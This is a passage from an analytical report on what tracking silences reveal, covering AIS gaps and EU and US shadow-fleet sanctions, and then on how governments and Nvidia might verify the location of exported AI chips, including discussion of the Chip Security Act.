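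Raising reliability from 50% to 90% hardly changes the number of owners who hide something, but it makes silence stronger evidence because it removes most of the innocent ships from the silent group. Raising it to 99% also reduces the number who hide, because silent owners then score so low that only the worst owners score better by staying silent.

Ships with failed recorders are, on average, treated worse than they deserve, because no one can tell whether they are hiding something. When nine in ten recorders work, the 100 ships with failed recorders deserve 0.5 on average but get 0.24. Even when 99% of recorders work, a tenth of the silent ships have nothing to hide, and they get the worst treatment of all.

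Jung and Kwon also describe how investors can sometimes discover afterwards that a manager was withholding information. Suppose a satellite image suggests that one of these tankers visited a sanctioned port, and the insurer cuts the tanker's score to 0.05. An owner whose record deserves 0.2 would now gain by producing the record, but doing so would reveal that the recorder had worked all along.

Penalizing sellers for withholding information can make them withhold more. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models an investigator who sometimes discovers that a seller withheld information. The seller must then pay the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment. In a wide range of cases, higher damages lead sellers to disclose less often. Buyers expect some compensation if they were misled, so they pay more for a product whose seller says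 nothing, which makes silence more attractive.

In the tanker example with 90% reliability, suppose investigators catch half of the owners who withhold, and each owner caught pays the insurer damages equal to the overvaluation. The score for silence rises from 0.24 to 0.30, and the number of owners who withhold rises from 216 to about 269. The effect depends on the damages going to the insurer, which sets the terms. A fine paid to the state would give the insurer no reason to be more generous to silent ships.

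### How evaders adapt

The data behind the Welch rule end in 2019 and the rule appeared in 2022, so crews in the data could not have adapted to it. If port officials began to act on its results, crews with something to hide would have a reason to avoid the kind of gap it flags. They could keep their silences within the range normal for honest crews, or send false reports and leave no gap.

If crews changed their behaviour to avoid being flagged, the false alarms caused by satellites and faulty aerials would continue. In a set of 1,000 long gaps, a third of them deliberate, the rule flags about 158 deliberate gaps and 25 with other causes. If crews stopped leaving four-fifths of those 158 deliberate gaps, 32 would remain alongside the same 25 false alarms, and the chance that a flagged gap was deliberate would fall from 86% to 56%. If they stopped leaving any of them, all the remaining flags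 would be false alarms.

The rule would have lost its value as evidence partly because it led crews to keep their silences short. A crew can do less during a short silence, so the rule still limits what it can hide. Officials could reasonably keep the rule for that reason, but they would have to stop treating a flag as a sign of guilt.

Honest crews adapt too, which can make silence stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose that 30 of every 100 deliberate switch-offs hide illegal fishing and 70 are for privacy or other lawful reasons. If officials start to question every switch-off, most of the crews with lawful reasons may decide that privacy isn't worth the trouble. If 56 of the 70 lawful switch-offs stop, but only 15 of the 30 illegal ones, the illegal share rises from 30% to 52%. The share would fall if poachers gave up switching off faster than honest crews did, so the effect depends on which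 group can more easily stay visible. Crews afraid of pirates would find that hard, so questioning every switch-off in dangerous waters might stop the illegal ones and leave those meant to avoid pirates.

False reporting does more damage to the argument, because Grossman, Milgrom and Dye all assume that whoever speaks tells the truth. AIS doesn't guarantee that, and some sanctioned tankers have already broadcast false positions. If guilty ships can produce a normal-looking track, both silence and an unbroken track become weaker evidence of whether a ship is guilty. Treating silence as suspicious encourages crews to report honestly only if someone also checks the reports.

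Officials may not notice the change if they inspect only ships that fall silent. Every offender they catch will then have fallen silent, so their records will seem to confirm that silence is the right thing to look for. They can avoid this by also inspecting some ships at random, including ones with perfect tracks. If they find offenders as often among the randomly chosen ships as among the silent ones, silence is no longer evidence of wrongdoing.

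## Rules that attach consequences to silence

An official who finds a ship's silence suspicious still needs a legal power to act on it. Some rules penalise switching off the tracking signal, whatever the ship was doing. Others make it grounds for questions or an inspection. Authorities can also use the silence as evidence of a separate offence, such as carrying sanctioned oil or fishing in a closed area. The standard of proof varies with the consequence. A port may turn a ship away on suspicion, but a criminal court normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

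### The European Union's port ban

In June 2023 the EU closed its ports to ships that unlawfully switch off AIS while carrying Russian oil. Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board writes in *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/1214 of 23 June 2023* (2023) that the ban applies when the authorities have "reasonable cause to suspect" that a ship interfered with, switched off or otherwise disabled its AIS in breach of SOLAS. They don't have to show where the ship went during the gap, or that its cargo broke any sanctions. According to The Maritime Executive's *EU Issues Stringent Sanctions on Russian STS Transfers, AIS Spoofing*, a pattern that suggests tampering, spoofing or going dark is enough in itself for a ban.

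The rule covers only illegal switch-offs, so a master who goes silent for a reason that SOLAS permits has not broken it. Member states can also waive the ban for safety or humanitarian reasons, for instance when a ship needs a port of refuge. But because suspicion is enough for a ban, a port authority could still turn away a ship whose transmitter really did fail if the crew can't persuade it that the failure was real.

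The safety exception may also protect some of the ships the EU most wants to stop. If a tanker carrying Russian oil goes silent in the Black Sea, where Ukraine attacks such ships, an official has to decide whether its master was hiding from drones or from sanctions enforcement.

The 2023 law also left open how long a port should stay closed to an offending ship, and Lloyd's List Intelligence's *EU Sanctions* reported that governments had not agreed on this. More seriously, the ban matters only to ships that want to use an EU port. The EU already restricts imports of Russian oil by sea, so a tanker that carries it to Asia may never need to enter one.

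### From port bans to a blacklist

In June 2024 the EU began sanctioning individual ships. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *EU sanction designated vessels*, a listed ship may not enter EU ports, anchorages or locks. EU companies may not insure, finance, crew, refuel or tow it, or transfer cargo with it. A tanker that never visits Europe can therefore still lose its European insurance.

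One of the nine grounds for listing applies to ships that carry Russian oil while engaging in "irregular and high-risk shipping practices", as defined in IMO Resolution A.1192(33). Mondaq's *The EU's 14th Sanctions Package & Shipping* includes switching off AIS or LRIT among these practices. A ship that does so can be listed on this ground only if it has also carried Russian oil. A tanker that broadcasts its true position throughout can still be listed for transferring cargo with a ship already on the list.

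The law firm Reed Smith reports in *EU's 21st sanctions package* (2026) that the EU listed most of the 41 ships it added in July 2026 under the ground that refers to the IMO resolution. The resolution also covers practices other than switching off AIS, so this doesn't show how many of the ships had done that. The Danish list doesn't show it either. It includes both tankers from the Gulf of Oman transfer described earlier, the Rozmarine (which went silent) and the Prisma (which broadcast a false position). It gives the dates of their listings, May and July 2025, but not the reasons.

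The exceptions mainly protect crews and coasts. A listed ship may seek refuge in an emergency, and pilots may still guide it. If a ship is full of oil on the day the EU lists it, the authorities may allow it one emergency port call to unload, according to the European Commission's *Targeted Vessels* (2026). The call must normally take place within 30 days of the listing, but the Commission accepts 60 days in exceptional cases, for instance when the owner needs time to replace European insurance. Without such an allowance, the sanctions could leave a loaded tanker at sea with no insurance and nowhere to unload.

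### Switch-offs as a warning sign

The United States has relied more on advice to companies. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, issued an advisory to the shipping industry on 14 May 2020. The advisory identified AIS manipulation as a common way to conceal illicit activity, according to Hansson, Brandt and colleagues (2021), in *There can be legitimate reasons for switching off AIS*. The advisory focuses on repeated manipulation rather than single incidents, which helps protect a ship that had one breakdown. It recommends that companies check a ship's AIS history before hiring it.

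Later guidance from OFAC lists disabled or manipulated AIS alongside hidden ownership, disguised cargo origins and unproven insurers. A company that follows it would treat a gap in AIS signals as one warning sign and check for the others. Many companies pay for help with this work. Windward earned $37.2 million from compliance services, or about $170,000 per customer, according to figures it disclosed in March 2025, which Kravets cites in The Maritime Executive.

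In Resolution A.1192(33), IMO similarly asks flag and port states to seek out and inspect ships they suspect of switching off AIS, hiding their identity or sailing without adequate insurance, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Expresses Grave Concern as it Moves to Rein in Shadow Fleet*. As Lloyd's List notes, the recommendations are not binding, and IMO can't detain a ship itself. The resolution gained most of its practical force when the EU made the practices listed in it grounds for sanctions. The EU can now cut a ship off from European services for conduct that IMO described as a reason for inspection.

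Fisheries officers can use gaps in a similar way under the Port State Measures Agreement, a treaty on controlling foreign fishing vessels that seek to enter port. A suspicious AIS track can help them decide which boats to inspect. A boat's logbook, gear and catch may then explain the gap or provide evidence that the track could not.

### What a charterer has to prove

The 2020 advisory also recommended that shipping contracts include a "switch-off" clause. Steamship Mutual's *BIMCO Has Published an AIS Switch Off Clause* (2021) quotes the advisory's advice that companies be able to stop working with clients who show "a pattern of multiple instances of AIS manipulation". Charterers, the companies that hire ships, began to write their own clauses. Some let the charterer cancel if a transmitter stopped sending, even if the master had a lawful reason. A charterer who had found a cheaper ship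 could have used such a clause to get out of the contract.

The shipping association BIMCO drafted a standard alternative, *AIS Switch Off Clause 2021* (2021). The owner promises that it has not knowingly operated the ship's AIS contrary to IMO's guidelines in the six months before the ship reaches its first loading port, and that it will not do so during the charter. The parties can change the six-month period.

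Suppose a tracking service tells a charterer that a tanker went silent for 40 hours two months before loading. The charterer must first ask the owner for an explanation, and the owner has 72 hours to reply. If the log shows that the master switched off AIS in waters with pirates, the charterer may not cancel. If the owner has no such explanation, the charterer may cancel after the 72 hours, but only if the owner actually broke the promise.

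The charterer has to prove a breach. According to BIMCO's notes, it is not a breach if the AIS transmitter breaks down, if the crew switches it off lawfully and forgets to switch it back on, or if the crew wrongly believes that the guidelines allow the switch-off. An owner's failure to answer the request for an explanation does not by itself give the charterer a right to cancel. That refusal may be telling, but the charterer still has to establish the breach with information from elsewhere.

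BIMCO's clause is harsher than the US advice in one respect, because a single deliberate violation triggers it. BIMCO explains that nobody has defined how many switch-offs make a "pattern", and that even one could bring sanctions on the owner and expose the charterer to enforcement.

The notes and the clause also differ on what the charterer must prove. According to the notes, the switch-off must have been intended to evade sanctions, but the clause contains no such condition. An owner who knowingly broke the guidelines to hide a voyage from a commercial rival would seem to have breached the clause as written, but not as the notes describe it. That difference could decide an arbitration.

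### Silence as evidence of another offence

A gap is much less useful for proving what a ship did while it was silent. The EU's 2023 law also bars a ship that took part in a ship-to-ship transfer if the authorities have reasonable cause to suspect that its Russian oil cost more than the price cap allows. A 30-hour silence beside another tanker may suggest a transfer, but an official would need something like an invoice or a contract to establish the price of the oil.

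The EU partly avoided this problem by adding a duty to report transfers. A ship that plans a transfer in certain waters near EU coasts must notify the authorities at least 48 hours beforehand. If it doesn't, it can lose access to EU ports even if its oil was legal. Officials then need to show only that the transfer took place and that nobody notified them.

Listing a ship has a similar effect on criminal cases. In Germany, people who break the prohibitions on dealing with listed ships can face up to five years in prison, according to Kravets. A prosecutor would have to prove that a company dealt with a listed ship, but would not need to explain the ship's AIS gaps. Officials may therefore list a ship partly on evidence too weak to convict its owner, and the listing then exposes other people to prosecution. It is therefore important that owners can challenge a mistaken listing.

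Companies ashore can also face penalties when ships go silent. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned a Russian crewing agency, Aquamarine Ship Management. The EU said the agency had hired sailors for ships that switched off AIS to avoid detection, according to The Insider's *EU includes support ship and crewing agency on “shadow fleet” sanctions list*. It also cited poor insurance and unsafe operations.

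Officers usually need evidence of where a fishing boat was and what it was doing there. In the Oyang 77's case, the coast guard provided that evidence.

### What listed ships did next

The EU's list has grown quickly. Ship & Bunker's *EU Sanctions Expand to 632 Russian Shadow Fleet Vessels* reports the additions and removals in April 2026, and gCaptain's *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto in Sweeping 21st Sanctions* gives the total after the July additions.

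| Date | Change | Ships listed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | First 27 ships listed | 27 |
| 23 April 2026 | 46 added, 11 removed | 632 |
| July 2026 | 41 added | 673 |

Reed Smith gives the July total as 692 and attributes it to the EU Council's press release. The last entry in the legal annex is also numbered 692, and entry numbers can exceed the number of ships if the EU doesn't reuse the numbers of ships it has removed. The total of 673 fits the earlier count plus 41.

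Ship & Bunker reported that the 11 ships removed in April had returned to compliance. The figures imply that 597 ships were on the list before that round, so fewer than 2% were removed. Others may have stopped carrying Russian oil without applying for removal, or been scrapped. But the low removal rate suggests that listing seldom brings a ship back into ordinary trade.

Some ships kept sailing after they were listed. The Smyrtos had been on the EU's list for almost 11 months when British forces boarded it in the English Channel. The Virat, listed on the same day in July 2025, was off the Turkish coast when Ukraine attacked it that November. We know about these two ships because someone stopped or attacked them, so we can't infer from them what the average listed ship did.

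Another tanker, the Phoenix, shows how a ship can adapt. The EU listed it in February 2025 under the name Kiwala. According to Kravets, Estonia detained the ship, French commandos boarded it, and it flew Benin's flag without being registered there. It left France in October 2025, had a Russian registration by January 2026 and later carried crude oil between Russia and China. Kravets treats the ship partly as a symbol and does not vouch for every story about it. But a ship on that route has little need for European ports, and Russia offers access to state-sponsored insurance.

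The Atlantic Council reports that governments, including those of the Baltic Sea countries, France and India, also inspected and detained more shadow fleet ships in 2026 than in earlier years. Russia responded by sending military vessels to escort tankers through the English Channel and the Baltic. The increase in inspections and detentions shows that governments became more willing to act, but not that crews switched off AIS less often.

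Evidence about Russia's income doesn't settle that question either. An unnamed European source told Agence Europe (2026) that the oil price cap was highly effective, citing a 30% fall in Russia's revenues in 2025. Those revenues also depend on world oil prices, and the claim concerns the price cap, not the AIS rules. A better test would compare how often tankers went silent before and after the port ban took effect in July 2023, both on routes where they needed EU ports and on routes where they didn't.

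### Limited powers over passing ships

A coastal state that detects a silent tanker offshore may still have no right to stop it. Switching off AIS doesn't make a ship stateless, so a warship can't board it on that ground. Kravets argues that boarding a genuinely Russian ship in international waters would be an act of war. If so, pressure on other countries' registers to expel shadow fleet ships may have made some of those ships harder to board, because they moved to the Russian flag.

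Supporters can reply that governments have powers that don't depend on boarding a ship. They control their own ports, and they can forbid their own companies to serve a ship wherever it sails. They can also sanction the businesses that support it. In November 2026 the EU sanctioned an insurer for covering the Garuda, a tanker already on its sanctions list, according to PortNews' *EU sanctions tanker owners and managers tied to Russian oil trade*.

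A coastal state can also ask a passing ship questions by radio. In December 2024, 12 European countries announced that they would check the insurance of suspected shadow fleet ships. Estonia had asked more than 500 ships for proof of insurance by April 2025, and Britain more than 600 by January 2026, according to the Atlantic Council. Officials recorded which ships refused or gave false details and shared the records among 14 countries. Kravets writes that the EU then drew on this information for its sanctions lists. A ship with valid insurance could clear itself by answering, whereas an AIS gap on an old track may have an innocent cause that nobody can now confirm.

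Some EU rules go further and penalise refusals. Under the EU's sanctions on North Korea, a ship must be denied entry to port if it refused an inspection that its flag state had authorised. A refusal is a fairer basis for a penalty than a tracking gap alone, because the crew knew what the authorities wanted and chose not to cooperate.

However, these powers depend on the owner needing something that Europe controls, so they put little pressure on a tanker with a Russian flag, a Russian insurer and a Chinese buyer. On 23 November 2026 the Commission proposed banning all tankers insured in Russia and listing more than 70 further ships, according to PortNews' *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions* (2026). Officials could apply the insurance ban without deciding why a ship had gone silent. But the Commission did not explain how it would enforce the ban, and all 27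 member states have to agree. Greece blocked the previous package at first, and the version that passed exempted the transport of liquefied natural gas.

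## How the location of AI chips can be checked

Governments that restrict exports of AI chips know less about where the chips go than a coastal state knows about passing tankers, because most exported chips don't report their position. AI chips are powerful processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) sold by the US company Nvidia. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China and several other countries. A buyer elsewhere can promise to keep the chips and then pass them on to a restricted country.

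*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. No count of a hidden trade can be precise, but other evidence also points to active smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes that included purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers with more than $300 million worth of GPUs to China with paperwork that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). If the accusation is true, the paperwork named acceptable destinations, and discovering the fraud would have required checking on the servers themselves.

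Location verification means checking that a chip is at the location its owner has declared or its export licence lists. The method that has attracted the most interest measures how quickly the chip responds to a message.

### Timing a chip's reply

The think tank IAPS describes this delay-based method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places, usually in data centres. A check has four steps:

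1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to compute an answer to that challenge. The answer is an attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity.
3. The server stops the clock when the answer arrives and checks that it came from the right chip.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

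Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 × *t*/2 kilometres away. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the key prevents a different computer near the server from answering in the chip's place. But if someone copied the key from the chip, the reply would show only where the copy was.

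The measured time also includes the time the chip spends computing. If the chip needs 2 milliseconds to produce the attestation, the server measures 12 milliseconds instead of 10, and the distance limit grows to 1,200 kilometres. The chip's own clock doesn't affect the result, because the server does all the timing.

Radio and laser signals travel faster through air or space than signals do through fibre, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. A regulator who wants a limit that no technology can beat has to use this higher speed, which makes every circle on the map 50% wider.

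| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

A reply can't travel faster than light, so a quick one proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves almost nothing, because the operator may have delayed it, and ordinary internet traffic is often slowed by indirect routes and queues. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

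Someone who deliberately slows a chip's replies gains little if the regulator accepts only quick ones. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that extra delay widens the area where the chip could be, and that if this area includes a forbidden country, that is itself a reason to investigate.

### A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai

IAPS illustrates the method with real network measurements from a hypothetical landmark in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way between Osaka and a data centre in Tokyo. At fibre speed, a chip that replied this quickly would be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, too close to be in China. From Shanghai the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. The area within that limit includes much of China and all of Japan, so the reply can't show whether the chip has been smuggled.

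If the calculation makes the stricter assumption that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows from 933 to about 1,400 kilometres. Shanghai, roughly 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, is within that limit, so a chip that really was in Tokyo would fail the test. IAPS expects this to happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases, based on a moderate amount of experimentation with real landmarks.

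The remedy is to put landmarks closer to the chips. If a server in Tokyo received the answer after 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 300 kilometres of the server, even on the stricter calculation. IAPS thinks that several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world if the only aim is to show that chips are outside restricted countries. Africa and South America would need only a few each because they are far from China and Russia, but each major city in East Asia and Eastern Europe might need its own.

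A chip's location is hardest to check near a border. The Polish city of Gdansk, for example, is about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad, which belongs to Russia. A landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the chip answered within 1 millisecond, including the time to compute the attestation. That limit assumes signals travel at fibre speed. The stricter calculation, which assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, gives a limit of two-thirds of a millisecond.

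A regulator could instead estimate where a chip probably is by comparing its reply times to several landmarks with the usual delays on each route. With excellent landmark coverage, recent algorithms have brought the median error below 10 kilometres. But the estimate assumes that the chip's connection behaves like ordinary internet traffic, and a well-funded operator may be able to arrange one that doesn't. The maximum distance doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is better evidence when the owner has a reason to cheat.

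IAPS estimates that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. It estimates that each server would cost roughly $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to keep in a data centre. Fifty servers would therefore cost between $475,000 and $1.45 million over four years, which could exceed IAPS's total. These prices also exclude the engineers who would write and secure the software. Even ten times the higher total would be small compared with the $300 million worth of GPUs in the October case.

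### Satellites, inspections and declarations

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing, with errors of about 3 metres in good conditions. However, the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* They are also easy to forge. IAPS cites researchers from the University of Texas who used false GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. If a chip reports its own GPS position, the regulator has to trust equipment that the suspected smuggler controls.

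On-site inspection is the most direct method, but it is expensive, and an inspector who only counts servers may be fooled. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that an operator could send the real chips elsewhere and keep non-working replicas to show the inspector. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* therefore recommends random visits in which the inspector counts the servers and examines a few closely.

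The same proposal estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if inspectors favour sites with more chips. That is a modest number, but inspectors would be much more likely to visit large sites than small ones. Suppose they choose each site with a probability proportional to its number of chips. Over 420 inspections in six months, a site with 10,000 of the million chips would have a 98.5% chance of at least one visit, compared with only 19% for a site with 500. A smuggler who spread chips over many small buyers would therefore seldom face an inspection.

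Inspectors can also ask an operator to walk through the data centre with a video camera. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a video tour costs less than a visit but is easier to stage, and that an operator might use AI to generate the video.

The cheapest check is to have a company declare that it still has all its chips. The declaration is most useful when the company runs the data centre itself and would lose a great deal if the US government caught it lying. It does not expose a trader who intends to resell the chips, because that trader would sign it too.

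| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | The chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Slow replies are inconclusive, and the chip must be switched on and connected |
| Satellite positioning | A position to within a few metres | Forged signals, and poor reception indoors |
| On-site inspection | The machines are present on the day | Cost, replicas, and removal after the visit |
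| Video inspection | Much the same, at lower cost | Staged or generated video |
| Company declaration | The company accepts responsibility for the statement | It depends on the company's honesty and control |

Timed replies are the only method in the table that could check hundreds of thousands of chips every day without relying on a visitor or the owner's word. But a chip in a crate can't reply, so Avellar warns that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or storage, when a smuggler may well divert them. The first missed reply would come only after the chips should have been installed. Avellar suggests using timing as a first screen and sending inspectors or requesting video when something looks wrong. That would suit BIS, which has a small budget for the volume of trade it oversees. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects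 that would still leave it short of resources.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some form of location check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, and its backers then sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

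Unnamed people told the reporter Maggie Eastland that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill, and that the Act had changed little. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

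Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the text that Representative Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, offered for the House defence bill in June. It would let the Commerce Secretary choose among four kinds of check:

- periodic inspections or stock counts at the approved site;
- periodic declarations by a US company, its subsidiary or another reliable body, if the Secretary is satisfied that a US company keeps the chips under continuous and secure control;
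- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware (the built-in software that runs a device);
- other methods that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

The Act calls the declarations "attestations", but they are statements by companies, not cryptographic proofs produced by chips. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A chip in a US company's own data centre in Norway might need only a declaration, while one sold to a reseller in Malaysia might have to reply to a landmark. The Act therefore wouldn't guarantee that any chip's replies are timed.

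The June text counts its deadlines from the day the Act becomes law. The last column assumes that this happens on 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the checks it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require checks on exported chips | 31 December 2027 |
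| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess whether the checks need improvement | From 31 December 2028 |

The final rule may also require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once they have had reasonable time to investigate the failure or repair the fault. The Secretary could waive the Act's requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

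The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It seems not to cover chips already abroad unless they change hands, although the Act would separately let the Secretary verify where exported chips are. The Act would therefore do little about chips already in China.

Some critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, criticizes the committee's version, which has the same wording on inspections. Rehman fairly points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so an operator who knows the date can prepare. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait. The Commerce Department could meet both objections without a change in the law by finishing its regulations early and including surprise visits in them.

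### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has started to require location checks that the law does not yet require. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, verifies which Nvidia chips a customer has and where they are. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, so that BIS can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out computers for AI. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

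The new measures are a marked change for Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They came the week he was due to answer senators' questions about export controls, while Congress was settling the final defence bill. Nvidia may have hoped to show that it could police its own customers.

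Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which shows that the software works on a large scale, but that is less than a quarter of the number of chips estimated to have been smuggled into China in two years. Before the new requirement, customers chose whether to install it, and smugglers had strong reasons not to. The requirement should bring in some less willing customers, but it doesn't apply to a company that buys servers through a reseller and isn't a neocloud. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

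A location check also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and the chips would pass every test because they had never left the building. The Commerce Department addressed this separately with a rule on remote access, announced on 16 November, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

### The dispute over feasibility

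The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The same article relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use its own location software, which makes his account easier to believe.

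It is now hard to argue that locating chips is infeasible when their owners cooperate. No new hardware seems necessary, because IAPS finds that Nvidia's and AMD's chips already contain security modules that could probably produce the attestations after a firmware update. A stronger objection is that the methods are untested against owners who try to defeat them. According to IAPS, most academic work on locating remote computers doesn't consider such owners. A tool that works for 100,000 willing customers' chips hasn't been tested against them either.

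IAPS thinks that even imperfect checks would deter companies that have much to lose from being caught, and probably also those that would spend heavily to cheat but still want to avoid detection. It thinks a government that doesn't mind being caught could get round the checks, at some cost. Supporters can accept this and still favour the Act, since much smuggling runs through resellers and front companies that need to look legitimate. IAPS adds that a central register listing each chip's owner and declared location would make cheating much harder, because a smuggler would then need chips registered close to their real location.

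The industry's best argument may be the burden of false alarms. If a strict test failed 500,000 out of a million honest chips, companies would have to explain every failure, and customers might prefer a foreign chip that didn't require the test. More landmarks would reduce the number of false alarms, but nobody has published a failure rate for a full network. The Commerce Department could measure that rate by running a trial before it writes the final rule.

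Supporters sometimes promise more precision than a cheap system can provide. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Act, describes the check as verifying that a chip stays within a 50-mile radius. A signal in optical fibre travels 50 miles (80 kilometres) and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so the chip would have to answer within that time. That would require a landmark near every data centre, whereas the several dozen that IAPS proposes could show only that most chips are not in a restricted country.

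### Privacy and backdoors

A timed reply doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that data-centre operators already monitor each GPU's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about a company's work than its location does. It also argues that location data would stay with companies unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering to report. The June text doesn't guarantee this, because it would let the Commerce Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, and require companies to supply the information. This record could serve as the register that IAPS wants, but it would also show the US government where foreign companies keep their most valuable computers.

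Critics compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for an encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to read the messages. A location check doesn't work like that, since signing a random number gives nobody access to the owner's data. The comparison is more useful as a warning about security, because a function that answers messages from outside has to run in a sensitive part of the chip, and a mistake in its code could expose every chip of that model to attack. The June text requires the Commerce Department to study whether stronger checks would introduce new vulnerabilities.

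Foreign customers have another reason for concern, because an update could add functions to firmware that today only proves a chip's location. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip would stop working or slow down if nobody could verify its location. A government that depended on such chips for its hospitals or its army could reasonably ask whether the US government might switch them off.

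The June text is only partly reassuring. It states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, hardware changes or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. But this wording does not forbid a kill switch, and the text leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact. An explicit ban would answer the objection better, as would letting independent experts inspect the firmware.

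Supporters reply that location checks could make trade freer. Under the June text, the Commerce Department must consider relaxing export rules for chips with these checks, and IAPS argues that the checks could reduce the need to restrict sales to whole countries. A buyer in Malaysia that can't get chips today because some of its neighbours smuggle them might welcome a check that shows its own chips are still there.

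## What ship tracking teaches about tracking chips

Location checks on chips, like AIS and VMS, produce a series of reports, some of which never arrive. A chip's record is easier to interpret in one way, because ships move all the time but an installed chip usually stays in one building for years. A confirmed reply from another country is therefore a clear sign of trouble. But officials can look for a silent ship with radar, and they have no similar way to find a silent chip.

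### Proof of identity

Anyone can put another ship's number in an AIS message, as the New Konk did. A chip's attestation is much better proof of identity, but only while its key stays secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key.

Tee and Happel suggest identifying chips by their hardware instead. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, so the same program runs slightly differently on each. In their program, a chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms a fingerprint. A starting number, called a seed, sets the conditions of the race, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record every chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. A server could later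 send the chip one of those seeds, compare the resulting fingerprint with the record, and never use that seed again, so nobody could pass the check by repeating an old fingerprint.

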